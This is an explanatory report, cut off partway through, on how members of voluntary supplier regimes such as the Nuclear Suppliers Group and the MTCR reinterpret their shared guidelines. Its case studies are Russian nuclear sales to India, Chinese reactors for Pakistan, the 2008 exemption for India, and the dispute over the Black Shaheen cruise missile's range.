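# How members of voluntary technology control regimes reinterpret their own rules, and what this means for AI

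## What are voluntary supplier regimes, and what counts as reinterpreting their rules?

An export control is a law that requires companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or know-how abroad. These laws cover weapons and dual-use items, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. If one country refuses a sale but the buyer can get the same goods from another, the refusal achieves little and a foreign competitor gets the sale. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, gives both points as reasons for governments to coordinate.

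A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common guidelines and control lists for a sensitive technology. Four operate today: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. None of them rests on a treaty, and their guidelines bind members politically but not legally. Each member applies the guidelines through its own law and decides on its own licences. A government can therefore stay in the group, leave the shared text as it is, and announce that the text permits a sale the other members thought it ruled out. In this report, a member reinterprets a shared rule when it changes its view of what the rule permits, without the rule changing and without the other members' agreement.

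### The four regimes

| Regime | Began | Members | What its lists cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material, reactors, fuel-cycle plants; related dual-use goods |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 and the European Union | Chemicals, pathogens and equipment useful for chemical or biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | Rockets, unmanned aircraft, their parts and materials |
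| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms; a broad range of dual-use goods, including electronics and computers |

Western governments had an earlier model in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which most NATO members, Japan and Australia used during the Cold War to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. CoCom worked largely out of public view, and its members decided jointly on one another's requests for exceptions. They dissolved it in 1994. The present regimes publish their rules, name no target country and, as Casey notes, include states whose security interests conflict.

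The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began as a way to resolve differing interpretations of a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars its parties from supplying non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, unless the material is under international inspection. The treaty does not define that phrase. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, 2007) describes how the fifteen states of the Zangger Committee met between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a definition, partly because a supplier with a looser reading would have a commercial advantage. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, seven suppliers began meeting in London in 1975, including France and Japan, which were not then parties to the treaty. The NSG still describes the purpose of those meetings as a consistent interpretation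 among the major suppliers.

The London group finished its guidelines in 1977 but held no regular meetings until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme revived it. In 1992 its members added a list of dual-use goods and a much stricter condition for nuclear sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. The buyer must accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all its nuclear activities and not only of the facility a supplier provides. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes two exceptions. A member may supply a country without such safeguards in exceptional cases, when it judges the sale essential for the safe operation of an existing facility that is under inspection. The condition also does not apply to contracts or agreements made before 3 April 1992, an exemption known as grandfathering.

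Seven industrial democracies announced the MTCR in April 1987, after four years of talks. They set the threshold at missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explaining that 500 kg is about the mass of a simple nuclear weapon, and 300 km is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where the negotiators thought such a weapon likely to be used. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that meet this threshold, along with their major subsystems. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to these items, which means they refuse exports except in rare, well-justified cases. Category II covers less sensitive components and materials, as well as complete missiles that reach 300 km with a smaller payload. The MTCR allows members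 "greater flexibility" over these items. The only exports it prohibits outright are factories for Category I items.

Australia convened the Australia Group after United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and it emerged that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, counts five categories of items on the group's lists: precursor chemicals, chemical plant and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Many governments outside the group copy the lists into their own law, which is why Brockmann (2025) calls them de facto international standards in *The Australia Group at 40*.

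Wassenaar is CoCom's direct successor. CoCom's members kept its lists in force nationally from 1994 while they negotiated a replacement, and 33 states, including Russia, founded Wassenaar in 1996. Its declared aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and related technology. Members therefore report to each other every six months on their arms transfers to countries outside the group, and on the sales of certain dual-use goods to those countries that they made or refused.

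### One application, step by step

Suppose a firm in Arland, an imaginary member of the Australia Group, receives an order for corrosion-resistant reaction vessels from a pesticide maker in Bessia, which is not a member. Pesticide plants and nerve agent plants both need such vessels.

Long before the order, technical experts from the member states agree on a description of the vessels, and the members add it to the shared list. The entry requires the firm to get a licence only once Arland has written it into its own law. EU members take this step collectively. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had updated the EU's list to match decisions that the members of Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the NSG took in 2025. If the vessels had not been on the list, Arland could still have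 required a licence under a catch-all rule by telling the firm that the goods might be meant for a chemical weapons programme.

The application then goes to a licensing officer in Arland's government, who applies the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). The officer weighs Bessia's chemical activities and ambitions, the plausibility of the stated use, the role of any broker, the buyer's record, and the quality of Bessia's own export controls. Arland must refuse if it judges that the vessels are intended for a weapons programme or that there is "a significant risk of diversion". Suppose the file shows a real pesticide plant, an unfamiliar broker in a third country, and a refusal five years ago to a related company. Two careful officers could disagree about whether the risk is significant. The guidelines contain no test that would settle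 the matter, and they leave the decision to "the sole and sovereign judgment of the Government".

If Arland refuses, it sends the other members a denial notification. If the Bessian buyer then tries a firm in another member state, that state has to consult Arland before approving an essentially identical sale, but it does not need Arland's consent.

If Arland approves the sale, no other member votes on it. Under all four regimes, each government alone decides on its own export licences, a principle called national discretion. In June the Australia Group (2026) repeated that its members "determine proliferation risks for themselves". The NSG takes no collective decisions on licence applications. The MTCR has no regime-wide compliance or verification procedure, and the governments concerned discuss questions about a member's conduct bilaterally.

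Finally, suppose Arland's officials think the entry for reaction vessels catches too much harmless trade. They can propose new wording to the experts and then to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, which decides by consensus, so a single objection blocks the change. Changes do get through, and the Australia Group revised its lists again this June. But negotiations are often lengthy, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed in June 2026, and Russian vetoes have blocked new entries in the three regimes Russia belongs to.

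### Amendment, breach, exit and reinterpretation

Now let Arland's government want a sale that the guidelines, as the other members read them, rule out. It has four courses.

A member can seek an amendment, which changes the shared text itself. The MTCR's members have done this several times. In 1992 and 1993 they extended the regime to cover chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. According to Spector, they did so by rewording the opening sentence of the guidelines and widening the presumption of denial to any missile that a government judges to be meant for such weapons. In 2003 they added a requirement to have catch-all controls. An amendment changes the rule for all members at once, and they all know that it has changed.

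Arland can also commit a breach, which is conduct that breaks a rule on any reading the other members accept. Exporting a complete factory for Category I rockets would be a breach. No regime has a formal mechanism to punish breaches. The consequences are political, except that an American law backs the missile rules with sanctions, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

Arland can also leave the regime, since membership is voluntary. But it would give up its vote on the lists and its access to what other governments know about suspicious buyers, and it would lose some of its standing as a responsible supplier.

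Reinterpretation avoids the main cost of each of these courses. Arland needs nobody's consent, admits no violation and keeps its seat.

A government reinterprets a rule when it changes its understanding of the rule so that a whole class of sales becomes acceptable, or a sale becomes acceptable on grounds it had not previously recognised. An officer who approves a borderline order has only applied the rule, perhaps badly. A reading that all members adopt together is not a reinterpretation in this sense either. According to NTI, the MTCR's members jointly clarified in 2009 what "production facilities" meant in their one outright ban. The words stayed the same, but all members had agreed on their meaning, so the effect was close to an amendment. The contested cases all involve looser readings, since stricter ones raise no difficulty: the Australia Group's guidelines, for example, expressly leave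 members free to add conditions or control unlisted items.

Reinterpretation is harder to distinguish from breach, because the difference depends on how other governments react as well as on the text. If every other member rejects Arland's reading, the sale is a breach. If some accept the reading and others protest, the rule now has two meanings within the regime. When governments do not state a position, an observer has to infer acceptance or rejection from protests, silence and whether other members start to make similar sales.

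A government can misread a regime's rules even though the decision to export is its own "sole and sovereign" judgement. The guidelines leave the decision on a transfer to each government, but they do not give it authority over what "strong presumption" or "essential for safe operation" means for everyone else. The members themselves claim that the rules have a shared meaning. The MTCR presents its bilateral talks as a means to "a common understanding", and the NSG lists harmonised "standards and interpretations" among the benefits of its guidelines. However, the members have created no body that could declare what that shared meaning is.

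### Why a rereading is usually available

Much of the important wording is open to interpretation. The MTCR guidelines use the phrases "particular restraint", "strong presumption to deny" and "only on rare occasions", but they give no figure for "rare" and no list of reasons strong enough to overcome the presumption. They also provide for members to consider all transfers of listed items "on a case-by-case basis", a phrase that elsewhere in export licensing describes a standard with no starting presumption either way. A government that wants to approve a Category I sale can cite that provision, while its critics can cite the presumption. Some vagueness was probably necessary for agreement among governments as far apart as those of the United States and the Soviet Union, which both helped to write the first nuclear guidelines. Some is unavoidable because nobody writing a general rule can foresee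 every product.

But precise wording goes out of date, and consensus makes it slow to replace. The 500 kg and 300 km figures date from a time when few people expected large drones to become ordinary military equipment. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, which defends a change in American drone policy, calls the regime "gravely out of date" as applied to many of these aircraft. That alone is an argument for amending the rules. It becomes an argument for reinterpreting them when a government adds that an amendment could not be agreed, a claim that growth in membership has strengthened. The European Leadership Network (2023), a security policy institute, warned that each new state in the NSG complicates decisions that need everyone's agreement.

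The consensus rule prevents a member from loosening the guidelines alone, but it also lets a member that has reinterpreted them block any amendment that would rule out its reading. Governments that object can protest, retaliate outside the regime, or accept the new reading.

National discretion removes the last obstacle to reinterpretation, because each member of a supplier regime interprets the guidelines and applies them to its own exporters without facing a later ruling. A company that reads a vague domestic statute generously, by contrast, knows that a judge may later disagree. Members also have an interest in the answer, since a sale may bring money, jobs or an ally's goodwill.

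### Five kinds of rereading

Governments have used these openings in five main ways:

- Stretching an exception means applying a narrow exemption, such as the NSG's allowance for reactor safety, to sales well beyond the situation for which the members wrote it.
- Extending a grandfathered deal means treating a new sale as part of a contract or agreement that predates the rule, or that predates the seller's own membership.
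- Choosing a favourable measurement means testing or defining an item's performance in whichever way puts it under a numerical limit.
- Moving an item to a milder category means licensing something that fits the definition of the strictest class under the standard for a less sensitive one.
- Treating a presumption as easily overcome means keeping a strong presumption of denial in the text while approving sales to favoured buyers as a matter of course.

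A single policy can combine several kinds of reinterpretation. For example, a government that moves a drone into a less restricted category also frees it from the presumption of denial.

Governments vary in how openly they reinterpret the rules. A reinterpretation needs no vote, new text or notice of departure, and the regimes' confidentiality can hide it further. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, for example, confirms that members keep their deliberations in confidence. Yet some governments have announced their new readings and argued for them in detail. The United States publicly defended its 2020 decision on large drones at length, and in January 2025 the White House publicised a presidential memorandum that gave officials more flexibility over certain Category I exports to trusted partners. The known cases therefore lean towards governments that chose to explain themselves,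 or whose sales were too large to conceal. Outsiders would find much less evidence if a licensing office simply began to approve exports it used to refuse.

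## How did nuclear suppliers justify sales to India and Pakistan that their guidelines seemed to bar?

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and neither has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises only the five countries that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the NSG's guidelines. Since 1992 members have been supposed to refuse them reactors and reactor fuel unless they accept full-scope safeguards. Both decline, because inspectors would then have access to the plants that make material for their weapons. Russia has nevertheless sold India fuel and two large reactors, and China has sold Pakistan a series of reactors, the latest still under construction. Both governments said that exceptions in the guidelines covered these sales. In 2008 the United States instead persuaded the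 whole group to exempt India.

### The wording of paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 of the guidelines sets out the condition and its exceptions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, circulates the guidelines for the group, and its *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2000) contains the version in force when Russia made its fuel deal. Paragraph 4(a) sets the full-scope condition, which applies to everything on the "trigger list", the NSG's list of nuclear material, reactors and equipment made specially for nuclear use.

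Paragraph 4(b), the safety exception, covers "exceptional cases" in which supplies for a plant under IAEA inspection are "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities". The supplying member should inform the others and, "if appropriate", consult them. The paragraph does not specify who decides whether supplies are essential.

Paragraph 4(c) is the grandfather clause, which exempts "agreements or contracts" dating from 3 April 1992 or earlier. For a country that adheres to the guidelines later, the condition "only applies to agreements (to be) drawn up after their date of adherence". The guidelines define neither "agreements" nor "contracts". In nuclear trade, two governments usually sign a general cooperation agreement first, and their companies sign contracts for particular plants later, sometimes decades later. The exemption can last as long as the general agreement if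 the clause protects everything done under it, but ends when the plants are finished if the clause protects only particular sales.

Paragraph 4(d) limits both exceptions. The IAEA must still inspect whatever the member supplies, and suppliers undertake to "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of full-scope safeguards under the exempted agreements. The drafters evidently expected the exemptions to shrink over time, though they set no deadline.

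The members soon tried to tighten the safety exception. A working group they set up in 1993 produced a definition, which Anthony (2002), in *Multilateral export controls*, dates to 1994. A transfer qualified only if it was essential "to prevent or correct a radiological hazard" that posed a significant danger to public health and that no other means could realistically address. The members adopted this definition as a common understanding but did not add it to the guidelines. *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, an analysis from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA that quotes internal reports by the group's chairs, adds that the working group did not define the phrase "agreements or contracts".

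### Russia's fuel for Tarapur

India's Tarapur plant has two reactors that American companies built in the late 1960s. They run on imported low-enriched uranium, and India lost one supplier after another. The United States provided fuel until 1980, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. France then supplied it until 1991, when it decided to sell fuel only to countries with full-scope safeguards. China, which was not yet in the NSG, agreed to supply fuel in 1995 and stopped after India's 1998 nuclear tests.

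India then approached Russia, whose law was at that time stricter than the guidelines. President Boris Yeltsin had written the full-scope condition into Russian law on 27 March 1992 with Decree 312, which contained no safety exception. On 7 May 2000, at the start of Vladimir Putin's presidency, Russia amended the decree to add one. Anthony and colleagues point out that this brought Russian law into line with the guidelines, so the amendment did not itself reinterpret them. But it gave the government a legal basis for the sale that followed. On 16 August a fuel plant near Moscow agreed to supply Tarapur with about 58 tonnes of uranium dioxide pellets, enriched to between 1.66 and 2.6 per cent. The Ministry of Atomic Energy declared that the safety exception covered the sale.

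Moscow argued that the Tarapur reactors would become unsafe if India kept burning the fuel they already held. It also argued that the usual case against supplying fuel was weak because India had already shown that it could make nuclear weapons without using Tarapur.

Members discussed the sale at a special plenary in December 2000, where Russia presented two technical arguments that Tarapur faced a potential hazard. Several governments replied that the 1994 understanding covered only imminent hazards, and that a country able to avert a danger by itself could not use the exception to get outside help. The US State Department later reported that an "overwhelming majority" considered the sale inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Anthony found that only Belarus supported the Russian position. Russia's minister of atomic energy, Yevgeny Adamov, hinted publicly that Russia could leave if the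 group kept obstructing its nuclear trade. Deliveries began in mid-February 2001, and Washington called them a violation and asked Russia to cancel the arrangement. Putin dismissed Adamov in March, possibly for reasons unrelated to India, and his successor, Alexander Rumyantsev, confirmed in April that Russia would fulfil the contract.

Parts of the Russian case fit paragraph 4(b) well. Tarapur was an existing facility, the IAEA inspected it, and the other members knew about the sale before Russia shipped the fuel. The dispute was over whether the fuel was "essential" and the case "exceptional". On these points the 1994 understanding supports the critics less than they claimed. It does not contain the word "imminent", and it allows a supplier to act to "prevent" a hazard, so the supplier need not wait until the hazard is imminent.

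The requirement that no other means could realistically meet the danger is much harder for Russia to satisfy, because India could have shut the reactors down. One unnamed official told a trade journal at the time that "if the reactors are unsafe, then they shouldn't operate". Even under this strict reading, a supplier could provide parts for cooling, monitoring and secure storage of spent fuel, which a reactor still needs after it shuts down. A defender of the sale would therefore go too far in arguing that the exception would cover nothing because any reactor can be shut down. Moscow's reading is too broad, because every reactor uses up its fuel. If refuelling counts as a safety measure, the exception covers every inspected reactor in a country without full-scope safeguards, indefinitely.

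The argument about India's existing weapons has no basis in paragraph 4, because the guidelines contain no exception for countries that already have the bomb. The fuel may well have made no difference to India's arsenal, but that was an argument for changing the rule. Russia also pressed for a change. In 2000 and 2001 it reportedly proposed that India become an "associate member" of the group and got "a very negative response".

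The Tarapur sale comes close to a breach, since every member except Russia and Belarus opposed it, and several governments called it one. The group could not jointly conclude that it was a breach because Russia and Belarus could withhold consent. Some members warned that they might have to review their own positions if one state could trade in this way. At its next plenary, in May 2001, the group set up a standing Consultative Group where members could discuss how to interpret the guidelines, among other things, but gave it no power to settle such questions.

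Russia used the exception again five years later. Rediff's *Russia to supply N-fuel for Tarapur* (2006) reported in March that Russia would sell Tarapur about 60 tonnes more. An official of the Russian atomic energy agency cited the safety exception, and the Indian foreign ministry noted that Russia had approached the NSG about it. The contract reportedly also included natural uranium for a power station in Rajasthan.

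The American response had changed by then. In July 2005 President George W. Bush had promised to help India obtain full civil nuclear trade, including "expeditious consideration" of fuel for Tarapur. A State Department spokesman now accepted that India needed the fuel, and objected only that India should first carry out its side of the bargain. The text of paragraph 4(b) was the same as in 2001, but Washington now expected the rule to be relaxed.

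### Kudankulam, a sale that fits the grandfather clause

Russia also supplied two reactors of about 1,000 MW each for Kudankulam, in Tamil Nadu. Mikhail Gorbachev and Rajiv Gandhi had signed the agreement for them on 20 November 1988, more than three years before the cut-off date in paragraph 4(c).

The United States objected to this sale too, arguing that the specific contracts, which Russia and India concluded only in 1997 and 1998, conflicted with the 1992 condition. NSG members tried and failed to talk Russia out of the sale in 1998. Russia had the stronger argument on the text. The clause exempts "agreements or contracts", so an early agreement is enough even if the contracts come later. The 1988 document was an agreement to sell particular reactors, which is much more specific than a declaration that two countries would cooperate on nuclear energy.

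The deal changed after the cut-off. The 1988 agreement provided for the spent fuel to return to the Soviet Union for reprocessing, but under the later arrangement it stays in India under IAEA safeguards. The buyer, the site and the two reactors stayed the same, and the reactors came under inspection as paragraph 4(d) requires, though a strict critic could argue that a revised deal is a new one.

Russia also treated the exemption as limited to those two reactors, despite a strong commercial interest in going further. Foreign orders, including India's, had kept its nuclear industry alive through the 1990s. According to Indian reports, Moscow offered four more reactors for the site in January 2001. Yet Rumyantsev acknowledged that April that the guidelines restricted new reactor sales to India, and he hoped for "some sort of memorandum" within the group to allow them. In 2003 his ministry even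 proposed mooring floating nuclear power plants off the Indian coast, with Russian crews, and selling India the electricity, so that it would not have to transfer a reactor. Sergei Kirienko, who succeeded Rumyantsev, repeated in 2006 that further reactors would have to wait for a change in the rules. Although Russia had stretched the safety exception a long way at Tarapur, it did not try to stretch the grandfather clause by claiming that the 1988 agreement covered an expansion of the same plant.

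### China's reactors in Pakistan

China stayed out of the NSG until 2004, and its main reservation concerned Pakistan. In 1996 the group's envoy reported that China would not accept full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. In 2001 the Chinese ambassador warned that the condition could affect "existing and potential future cooperation" with Pakistan. A year later Chinese officials asked how the grandfather clause worked. The group's chair reported explaining it and telling them that members held "differing views on whether it might apply in particular instances".

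China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in January 2004 and became a member that June. The nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs has published two accounts of what China told the other members about Pakistan. *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2010) reports that China listed what its existing agreement with Pakistan allowed it to supply: a second power reactor at Chashma in Punjab, some small research reactors, and fuel for all of these. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) adds that, according to people who were there, China also said it had no intention of selling Pakistan any further power reactors.

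Pakistani officials announced two more reactors in April 2005, ten months after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The general agreement for the reactors, Chashma 3 and 4, followed in 2009, according to Patil's (2015) answer to a reader's question for IDSA. In March 2010, Hibbs saw them listed among a Chinese state company's construction projects on a display panel at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing.

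Shortly before the group's June 2010 plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand, Hibbs set out three options for China. It could ask for an exemption, as the United States had done for India; claim that an older agreement covered the reactors; or ignore the guidelines, since they are not legally binding. Diplomats told him that China had not yet chosen. At the plenary, the United States and several others asked China what it intended. Chinese officials replied that all current and future exports would follow the guidelines, and many in the room took this to mean that China regarded the reactors as grandfathered. According to a reply the German government later gave its parliament, China said explicitly on 21 September 2010 that a 2003 bilateral agreement covered Chashma 3 and 4.

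The other 45 members could not agree on a response. The State Department wanted China to request a formal exemption. Some governments feared that a request would start a long argument about diluting the guidelines, expose them individually to Chinese pressure, and perhaps lead China to leave the group if the request failed. Some thought it least damaging to let China cite the older agreement as its justification, though Hibbs doubted that this would be credible. The other members had some leverage, because China needed imported uranium and foreign suppliers for its own reactor programme. But China's share of world nuclear trade was growing fast, and the group would control much less of that trade without it. A year later Hibbs described the group's approach as close to "don't-ask-don't-tell".

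China then moved on to larger reactors. Construction of two Hualong One units at Karachi, of about 1,100 MW each, began in 2015 and 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Ground-breaking ceremony held for Pakistan's Chashma 5*. A fifth Chashma reactor followed under a 2017 cooperation agreement, with Chinese credit paying for most of the project, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*. The IAEA's governing board approved the safeguards agreement for the new unit in March 2026 (Pakistan Today, *IAEA approves safeguards agreement for Pakistan's Chashma-5 nuclear unit*, 2026). Engineers installed the inner dome of its containment building on 10 November, and the target for first electricity is September 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026). The same article reports that Pakistan's six operating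 reactors supply about 17 per cent of its power.

| Reactor | Approximate size | China's commitment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 300 MW | Before it joined the NSG | Operating |
| Chashma 2 | 300 MW | Before it joined; on the list it gave members in 2004 | Operating |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | 300 MW each | Announced 2005; general agreement 2009 | Operating |
| Karachi 2 and 3 | 1,100 MW each | Construction began 2015 and 2016 | Operating since 2021 and 2022 |
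| Chashma 5 | 1,200 MW | Agreement 2017; contract 2023 | Under construction |

Five of the seven reactors therefore lie outside the list that members remember from 2004, and they account for most of the generating capacity.

China's public defence has been brief. In 2016 the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, gave China a failing grade for its nuclear export controls because of these sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* reported the reply of Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, that the cooperation was entirely peaceful, supervised by the IAEA, and in accordance with the NSG's principles and both countries' international obligations. The IAEA does inspect these reactors, which helps guard against diversion. But since 1992 the guidelines have required more than inspection of the supplied plant. Hua did not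 address that requirement, from which only the grandfather clause could exempt the sales.

China could make a respectable case from the wording of the guidelines. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Pakistan on 15 September 1986 that has no end date and expressly covers the design, construction and operation of power reactors. For a late joiner, paragraph 4(c) applies the full-scope condition only to "agreements" drawn up after adherence, and the 1986 agreement came before China's. Three years before joining, China had also told the group of its concern about future trade with Pakistan. Given this history, IDSA thinks it very unlikely that China would have promised to end such trade.

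Still, there are good reasons to reject this reading. It would let China sell Pakistan any number of reactors forever, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that exempts past commitments, or with the undertaking in paragraph 4(d) to work towards full-scope safeguards under exempted agreements. China has also not relied consistently on the 1986 agreement, since its 2010 statement cited one from 2003. If the agreement for Chashma 5 dates from 2017, the grandfather clause can cover it only as an application of an older one. The 1986 text also names only a field of cooperation, whereas Moscow and Delhi had agreed on two particular reactors at Kudankulam before their cut-off date. *China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan* (Huang, 2023) notes that Beijing has long described its exports to Pakistan as grandfathered, and no joint finding by the group has contradicted it.

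### Why members could not hold China to its 2004 declaration

If Hibbs's sources are right, China itself had narrowed the grandfather clause in a declaration before it sold the later reactors. The United States went to the Christchurch meeting understanding that this declaration ruled out further power reactors. It should have been the best evidence against China's reading of the clause, but it turned out to be of little use.

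China's claim to have followed the guidelines is hard to disprove in public, partly because the NSG keeps its discussions confidential. According to the group's own account of how it works, contained in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), confidentiality lets members speak frankly and so helps them reach consensus. The NSG publishes its decisions but not the statements members make in meetings, so outsiders could not look up what China had promised there. In a published note of January 2004, China promised in general terms to follow the guidelines once admitted, and it can maintain that it has done so. To prove otherwise in public, a government would have had to disclose the group's private proceedings, and China could have disputed its version.

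The surviving accounts also leave room for dispute. A government that lists what an old agreement permits comes close to interpreting paragraph 4(c), and it contradicts itself if it later sells more. A statement that it has "no intention" of selling more is weaker, because intentions can change. The Arms Control Association maintained in 2016 that the exemption was "widely understood" to cover only the two reactors whose sale China had completed before it joined, but a published text would have been much easier to defend than a shared impression.

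Even with a perfect record, the members would have had to settle the matter by consensus, and China was by then a member. The others had the most influence before admission, when any one of them could have withheld consent until China put its list in writing. But they had been asking China to join for years. They also let it reverse the usual order, since other applicants had declared that they would follow the guidelines before applying, whereas China promised to follow them only after admission.

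### The 2008 exemption for India

The United States had a stronger interest in India than Russia did, but it faced a harder problem because both American law and the guidelines were obstacles to nuclear trade. In the joint statement of July 2005, Bush promised to seek changes in both. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear plants and to open the civilian ones to inspection. The plan India presented in March 2006 covered about 65 per cent of its nuclear capacity and excluded the rest, including the plants that served its weapons programme.

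The NSG discussed the idea for three years. Its 45 members worked through an American draft at an extraordinary plenary in Vienna from 4 to 6 September 2008 and adopted it "by consensus", according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The text of the decision, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), records India's undertakings, including the separation plan, stronger IAEA inspection rights at civilian plants, adherence to the NSG's guidelines, and a continued voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. It permits members, "notwithstanding" paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c), to sell India trigger-list items for peaceful use in civilian facilities that the IAEA inspects.

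That one word separates the exemption from the other cases. Russia and China both accepted that paragraph 4 applied and argued that it allowed their sales. In the 2008 decision, members conceded that paragraph 4 did not allow the sales and set it aside for a single buyer. The decision is closer to an amendment than to a reinterpretation, because every member agreed to it, anyone can read it, and it leaves the paragraph's meaning unchanged for all other countries. It also has limits that a unilateral reading lacks. At each plenary, members must report the transfers they have approved, and the group says they have done so at every regular meeting since. The transfers remain subject to the guidelines' special restraints on technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which the group tightened in 2011. The decision also meant that Russia no longer needed to rely on the safety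 exception at Tarapur or on Soviet-era agreements for further reactors at Kudankulam.

Many arms control advocates nonetheless considered the exemption much worse than anything Russia had done. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom argued that it violated the NPT and accused the United States of putting "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal.

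The critics' argument is partly about scale. When Russia alone sold fuel under a reading that almost everyone rejected, India gained one supplier, and the other members' protests kept the rule in force for them. After the exemption, India could buy from every member, and none could object that a sale was illegitimate. The parties to the NPT, a much larger group than the NSG, had also endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply at their 1995 conference. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, Hibbs reports, numerous states complained that India now had a better deal outside the treaty than they had inside it, because they had given up nuclear weapons to obtain civilian technology, while India had obtained the technology and kept its weapons. The conference reaffirmed the 1995 principle.

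India also conceded less than the list suggests. It already had a moratorium on testing, and it could end that moratorium. The text does not automatically stop trade if India tests again. Members would meet and consult, and then have to agree on what to do.

In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" and called the group's decision a recognition of the country's non-proliferation record. American officials argued that isolation had not stopped India's weapons programme, and that the agreement would bring more of its nuclear industry under inspection as it built new civilian reactors. India did open eight power reactors to IAEA inspectors for the first time.

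The critics have a strong case about the NPT. A condition is weaker if it exempts the one large market it was most likely to affect, even if the members adopted the exemption properly, and pressure on reluctant governments makes the consensus a poorer sign of agreement than it looks. Still, as a way of handling a rule that a powerful member wants to escape, the 2008 decision did less harm to the text than China's reading has done. The members continue to agree on what paragraph 4(a) requires and where India's exemption stops, but not on how many reactors China's 1986 cooperation agreement with Pakistan allows.

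The exemption also gave Pakistan and China a practical argument and made it harder for Washington to object to Chashma. It is doubtful that the exemption prompted the later Chinese sales, since Pakistan had announced Chashma 3 and 4 three months before Bush and Singh's joint statement. Pakistan has asked for the same treatment as India. In a 2011 interview, its ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva agreed that with such an exemption Pakistan would stop refusing to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. That year Hibbs and two colleagues proposed that the NSG set criteria under which any country without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civilian trade. The group has not exempted Pakistan, but Pakistan's reactor programme has gone ahead without an exemption.

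## How did France and Britain fit a cruise missile under the missile regime's limit?

The nuclear disputes were about loose words such as "essential" and "agreements", but governments have also disagreed about how to apply the MTCR's strictest rule, which uses numbers. Members apply the strong presumption of denial to any missile capable of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. When France sold the Black Shaheen cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the late 1990s, France and Britain, whose companies built it together, put its range below 300 km, while the United States put it above 400 km. The two sides assumed different flight heights, and the members had never agreed which height to use.

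### One missile, several ranges

The missile specialist Dennis Gormley pointed out in *The Neglected Dimension* (2002) that the members had written their original rules mainly with ballistic missiles in mind. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts, so engineers can work out its maximum range from a single best trajectory. A cruise missile is more like a small pilotless jet. Its engine runs all the way to the target, and its range depends on how it flies.

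Fuel use per kilometre depends mostly on drag, the resistance of the air. Pushing the missile's body forward takes less effort as the air thins. Holding the missile up takes more, because the wings have less air to work with. At a steady speed the total is roughly:

drag = A × ρ + B ÷ ρ

ρ is air density, and A and B are constants for a given missile and speed. For a fast missile near the ground, the A term is much larger than the B term, so climbing saves fuel until the two terms are equal.

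The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a missile burns 0.5 kg of fuel per kilometre at sea level, where 90 per cent of its drag comes from pushing forward and 10 per cent from staying up. At an altitude of 10 km the air is about a third as dense. The forward part falls from 90 to about 30, the lifting part rises from 10 to about 30, and the total drops from 100 to 60. If the speed and the engine's efficiency stay the same, the missile now burns 0.3 kg per kilometre. An aircraft releases it at height, so it spends no fuel on the climb. With a 500 kg warhead and 145 kg of fuel, it has at least three ranges:

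| Flight path of the illustrative missile | Range |
|---|---|
| Sea level all the way | 290 km |
| 10 km altitude, then sea level for the last 100 km | about 417 km |
| 10 km altitude all the way | about 483 km |

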